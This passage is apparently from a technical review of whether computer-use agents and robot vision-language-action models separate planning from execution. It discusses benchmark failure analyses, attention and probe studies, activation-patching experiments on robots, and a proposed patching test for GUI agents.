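| One accepted action | 42.37% | 6.56% | 52.94% |
| One accepted action, and the plan | 42.50% | 8.13% | 59.20% |
| Several accepted actions | 42.69% | 11.84% | 60.58% |
| Several accepted actions, and the plan | 43.13% | 13.24% | 63.13% |

Rewarding the plan raised task completion but barely changed the model's ability to find elements. Accepting several correct actions instead of one had the same pattern of effects, even though that reward concerns actions. The comparison therefore can't show that rewarding the plan improved a planner separately from an executor.

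### One model against a planner with a pair of hands

Engineers also build computer-use agents from two models. *GoClick* (2026) describes a typical pair. A large model on a server decides what to do and describes the element to act on, and a small model on the phone finds that element in the screenshot, a step called grounding.

*OS-MAP* (Chen, Chen et al., 2025) compared single models with pairs of models on 416 desktop tasks, of which people completed 71.9%. The models are now old, but the comparison is still useful because it includes tasks at different levels. In some, the user spells out each operation. In others, the user gives only a goal, and the agent has to work out a simple sequence of steps.

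| System | User gives each operation | User gives only a goal | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 12.0% | 1.3% | 1.9% |
| GPT-4o with Aguvis-7B | 4.0% | 4.7% | 3.4% |
| GPT-4o with GUI-Actor-7B | 40.0% | 15.1% | 11.5% |
| UI-TARS-72B alone | 48.0% | 14.0% | 11.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro alone | 8.0% | 10.6% | 7.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B alone | 32.0% | 7.9% | 6.6% |

The best pair and the best single model did equally well, but we can infer little from this about how the single model works. Because each pair consists of two separate models, one can be replaced without changing the other. Replacing Aguvis with GUI-Actor, while keeping GPT-4o as the planner, more than tripled the overall success rate.

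In the last two rows, Qwen did better when the user gave each operation, and Gemini did better when the model had to plan. This looks a little like a double dissociation, but the first column covers only 25 tasks, and Qwen's lead there is eight tasks to two. More importantly, the two models were trained differently. The results suggest that the two abilities can vary independently between models, but they don't show that either model handles them in separate parts.

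A single model can also do only half of the work. *ScaleCUA* (2025) describes models that have a mode for only locating elements for a separate planner, and UI-Venus-2 runs without written reasoning on grounding tasks. These setups are close to the execution test proposed in the introduction, but passing that test is weak evidence about control levels unless researchers have first damaged the model's own planning.

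### Wrong intentions and missed targets

If the planning and execution levels fail separately, one might expect an agent to sometimes choose the wrong button and sometimes choose the right button but miss it. Tao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding GUI Agent Localization Biases through Logit Sharpness*, found signs of both kinds of mistake in small grounding models. ShowUI-2B, for example, clicked inside the target 75.9% of the time and very close to it another 8.6%, so more than a third of its misses were near misses.

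To study the misses, Tao and colleagues scattered icons over a desktop background and asked the model to click one of them. They sorted wrong clicks into near misses, clicks at another icon, and clicks at nothing in particular, which were rare. These models write positions as digits, so if the right digit is 7, one would expect 6 and 8 to get fairly high probabilities too. They usually did for correct clicks, but often didn't when the model clicked at the wrong icon or at nothing in particular.

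This suggests that near misses and wrong choices have different causes. But the sorting rule first tests whether a click is close to the target, so a click on a neighbouring icon can count as a near miss even if the model chose the wrong icon. Picking an icon that matches a description is also still part of grounding, and the models in this test had no task to plan.

In complete tasks, missed targets seem to be a minor problem. *ElderBench* (2026), which tests phone agents on requests typical of older adults, examined 63 failed runs by an agent called AutoGLM. It attributed 36 failures to misunderstanding the request or the limits of what the agent could do, 21 to planning or losing track of progress, four to the state of the device, and only two to errors in seeing or clicking. The requests were often vague, which probably raised the number of misunderstandings.

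Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, reached a similar conclusion from 150 runs that five benchmarks had marked as failures. They first removed the runs in which the agent had actually succeeded or the task was impossible, such as reporting the battery level of a virtual machine that had no battery. About 15% of the verdicts were wrong in one of these ways. Among the 122 genuine failures, bad plans and failures to check results were much more common than failures of execution or grounding.

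These counts depend on how the judges infer what the agent intended. *Same Tasks, Different Apps* (2026) uses "grounding" for cases where the plan was right but the agent couldn't find or operate the element, and has a mixed category for cases where both planning and grounding failed. *OSReward* (2026) similarly counts something as an action error only if the plan and the target were correct. But a click is only a pair of coordinates, so if an agent clicks "Save As" when it should have clicked "Save", the judge has to consult its written reasoning to decide whether it chose the wrong button or missed the right one. That reasoning may not reflect what produced the click. *Tactile* (2026) makes a related complaint that acting from screenshots mixes together which object the agent intends, how it operates the object and how it confirms success.

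*CUADebug* (2026) and Dong and colleagues also trace each failed run to the mistake that caused the rest. This is sensible for repairing agents, but because each run gets only one root cause, it can hide how often an agent both plans and clicks badly.

Even perfect labels would not settle whether an agent has separate planning and execution levels, because grounding may just be easier, and because a single cause produced two kinds of error in the coffee-making network.

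### The target in the middle of the network

In *One Forward Beats Two*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined the layers of Qwen3-VL-4B, a model that can find screen elements from a description. At each layer, they measured which parts of the screenshot responded most strongly to the words of the instruction, then checked whether the strongest region covered the target. It did so 69.0% of the time on average at the best layer, which was between the 19th and 23rd depending on the benchmark, and 14.0% of the time at the last layer.

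Amplifying the model's attention to the regions it had picked out improved click accuracy by up to 2.2 percentage points, while amplifying attention to the same number of random regions helped little and sometimes reduced accuracy. So the information in the middle layers affects the click.

Liu and colleagues conclude that the model often finds the right region but loses it before writing the coordinates. That may be partly right, but the drop at the last layer isn't good evidence for it. They measured the response at the instruction's words, and the tokens that write the coordinates may already have got the information they need from earlier layers. If so, losing it at the last layer would not affect the coordinates.

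They also point to a large gap on the UI-Vision benchmark, where one of the five strongest regions covered the target 85.1% of the time but only 24.9% of clicks were correct. However, five regions allow five guesses, while the model gets only one click. The small gain from amplification suggests that weak attention to the right region explains only a little of the gap, although a better intervention might recover more.

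All of this concerns the executor, because the instruction already specifies which element to find. The experiment therefore can't show how a model chooses that element during a longer task. The same is true of *PixelOne* (Tian, Dong and colleagues, 2026), whose model uses one output stage to pick a small patch of the screen and another to pick a pixel inside it. Both stages do grounding, and the division between them is built into the model's design, as the two modules are in the Hierarchical Reasoning Model.

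There seems to be no published study that tests planning against execution inside a computer-use model. The nearest evidence comes from robots.

### Replaying another task in a robot

Many robot policies are vision-language-action models. They start from a model trained on images and text, then learn to turn camera images and an instruction into movements. Some do this with a single network, while others add an action expert, a second network that takes input from the image-and-text model and generates the movements.

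In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) studied five such models, plus a small policy without language, in more than 420,000 runs. Their main experiment extended activation patching over a whole run. They recorded a model's activity while it completed one task, then gave it a different scene and instruction and replaced its activity at every time step with the recording. They counted the result as an override if the arm's movement was closer to its movement in the recorded task than to its normal movement in the new one.

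They also left the instruction blank, tried to supply the missing goal by editing the model's activity at the instruction's positions, and checked whether the model again did the right task.

| Model | Streams tested separately | Override | Goal edit works |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | Yes | 99.6% | Yes |
| GR00T N1.5 | Yes | 57.0% | Yes |
| SmolVLA | Yes | 52.1% | Yes |
| X-VLA | No | 99.8% | Yes |
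| OpenVLA-OFT | No | 96.4% | No |

The 99.6% override rate in π0.5 is less surprising given how late Grant and colleagues seem to have intervened. They replaced the activity at all 50 positions that represent upcoming movements with recorded activity, in what appear to be the last two of the action expert's 18 layers. Very little computation remains after that point, so the intervention is close to replaying the recorded movements. The content of the recording matters, because a random change of the same size produced an override about half the time, which is chance on this measure. A high rate doesn't require an action expert, since OpenVLA-OFT has none and scored nearly as high.

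Tests on a real arm show that the late activity determines where the arm reaches. Grant and colleagues trained π0.5 to put a soft toy in a bowl and to stack blocks, then replayed the late activity recorded during one task while instructing the arm to do the other. The arm did the replayed task in 26 of 26 runs in one direction and 18 of 26 in the other, and never did so without the replay. They then moved the object the arm was supposed to pick up by 10 to 15 centimetres. With the replay, the arm reached for the object's old position in all 50 runs. Without it, the arm reached for the new position.

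So the late activity seems to specify a place to move to, and an earlier part of the computation must work out that place from the object's current position. This is a fairly clear order within execution, but it doesn't yet show where the model decides which object to move.

### Choosing the goal in one stream and moving in the other

The better evidence for two control levels comes from treating the streams separately. In SmolVLA, replaying activity in the action expert produced an override in 78.6% of cases, and the arm reached for the wrong place. Replaying activity in the image-and-text stream did so in only 25.6%, and the arm tended to stall. (The 52.1% in the table is the average of these two numbers, so it conceals the difference between the streams.)

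The stalling only weakly supports Grant and colleagues' conclusion that the image-and-text stream selects the goal and the action expert generates the movement. If the stream only selected the goal, giving it the activity for another goal should make the arm move competently towards that goal. Instead, the arm stopped moving, so execution was lost too, perhaps because the action expert received activity that didn't fit the scene.

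The goal edit is stronger evidence. In four models, it restored the right behaviour without an instruction, while random edits and edits from the wrong task did not. These models could evidently still carry out the movement once they had the goal. OpenVLA-OFT, which has no separate image-and-text stream, didn't respond to the edit. X-VLA did, but it wasn't among the three models whose streams Grant and colleagues tested separately, so the results don't exactly match that distinction.

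Probes found weaker evidence of the same division, and no single model showed both halves of it. In π0.5, probes identified the goal with 76.4% accuracy from the image-and-text stream and 62.6% from the action expert. In SmolVLA, the physical state of the scene was much easier to read from the action expert than from the image-and-text stream.

The action expert keeps drawing on the instruction while it computes the movement, rather than receiving the goal as a finished command. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, Wulff and Cangelosi (2026) changed words in the instruction and patched activity inside the action experts of π0.5 and GR00T N1.7. Reversing a direction, such as changing "left" to "right", had particularly large effects. In GR00T, the instruction mattered mainly at early layers that read from the image-and-text stream at regular intervals. In π0.5, it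 mattered at the earliest layers and again at some later ones. Wulff and Cangelosi hypothesize that this difference may come from the models' designs.

### An instruction that doesn't decide

A robot's goal often doesn't come from its instruction. Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Not in Control*, kept a scene fixed and changed the instruction to name a different object that was visible and within reach. Across four models in simulation, the robot went for the original object in 86.5% to 98.3% of runs and for the newly named one in 0.5% to 13.0%. Two of the models behaved similarly on real robots.

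Yet the models do respond to language. Replacing the instruction with a random sentence cut π0.5's success on one set of tasks from 98.0% to 11.7%. Jiang and colleagues also trained probes on activity at the instruction's tokens. In both models they examined, the probes identified the newly named object almost perfectly.

This resembles the gap between judgement and action in language-model agents, where probes could decode the better move but the model made a worse one. The probe's success is weaker evidence here, though, because the probe reads the tokens that name the object and may show only that the network has kept the word.

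A simpler explanation is that the models learned to rely on the scene. In many robot datasets, each arrangement of objects always appears with the same task, so a model can predict the demonstrated movement without using the instruction to choose an object. This fits Grant and colleagues' finding that, without an instruction, π0.5 still completed 31.6% of tasks in a set where the scene largely reveals the task, but only 5.8% where it doesn't. Jiang and colleagues also found that fine-tuning made the activity at the instruction's tokens depend more on the scene and less on the named object, though they don't claim that this causes the failure.

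An apparent goal representation in a robot may be a habitual response to the scene. To show that it works as a goal, researchers have to change it while the scene stays the same. Grant and colleagues ran this kind of test and report that replaying activity recorded under another instruction in the same scene could redirect the models with several streams.

### Does the separation need two streams?

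So far, the clearest separation of goal from movement appears in models whose designers built in two streams. Like the slow and fast units in Yamashita and Tani's robot, the streams can easily take on different functions during training. They also differ from the start, because one has learned about images and text before the robot training begins.

Evidence from single-stream models suggests a gradual change from planning the task to controlling the arm. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025) examined OpenVLA and a version of π0, both of which write movements as special tokens. The feed-forward step in each layer adds up a set of fixed patterns, and each pattern promotes some output tokens. Häon and colleagues counted how many of the promoted tokens were movement tokens. These were most common in the last layer but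 made up at least a few per cent in every layer.

They also strengthened patterns associated with "up" in OpenVLA, which moved the arm by an average of 0.086 along the measured axis when done in the late layers, compared with 0.007 in the early layers. Late layers therefore have more influence on movement, though "up" describes how to move rather than a goal.

These results don't rule out separate planning and execution levels inside a single stream. Counting the tokens that a pattern promotes is a crude guide to what an early layer does, and the failed attempt to edit the goal in OpenVLA-OFT tested only one kind of edit. Kobayashi and colleagues were also able to set subgoals in the middle layers of single-stream models. Those models' training data combined the same few destinations in many orders, whereas robot datasets often tie one scene to one task. Perhaps models form a separate goal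 representation mainly when the training data make it useful.

Computer-use models such as UI-Venus-2 are closer to OpenVLA than to π0.5, because one network writes the reasoning, the type of action and the coordinates. The results from two-stream robots therefore give no strong reason to expect a separate planner in computer-use models. Unlike those robots, computer-use models write out their reasoning, and the choice of a button can pass through that text to the click.

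Grant and colleagues' test with the displaced object would transfer well to computer-use models. A researcher could show a model a window with "Save" and "Print" buttons, switch off its written reasoning, and record its activity on a task that needs "Print". The researcher would then move the window across the screen, give the model a task that needs "Save", and patch in the recorded activity at one layer. If the model clicks "Print" in its new place, the patched activity carries the choice of button, and later layers compute the button's position. If it clicks where "Print" used to be, the activity carries only coordinates. Getting the first result at middle layers and the second at late layers would show that the model chooses the button before it computes where to click.

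A model can choose the next button without having planned several actions ahead. To test for a longer plan, a researcher could take two tasks that begin with the same click and differ only afterwards, patch activity from one task into the other before that first click, and see whether the later clicks change.
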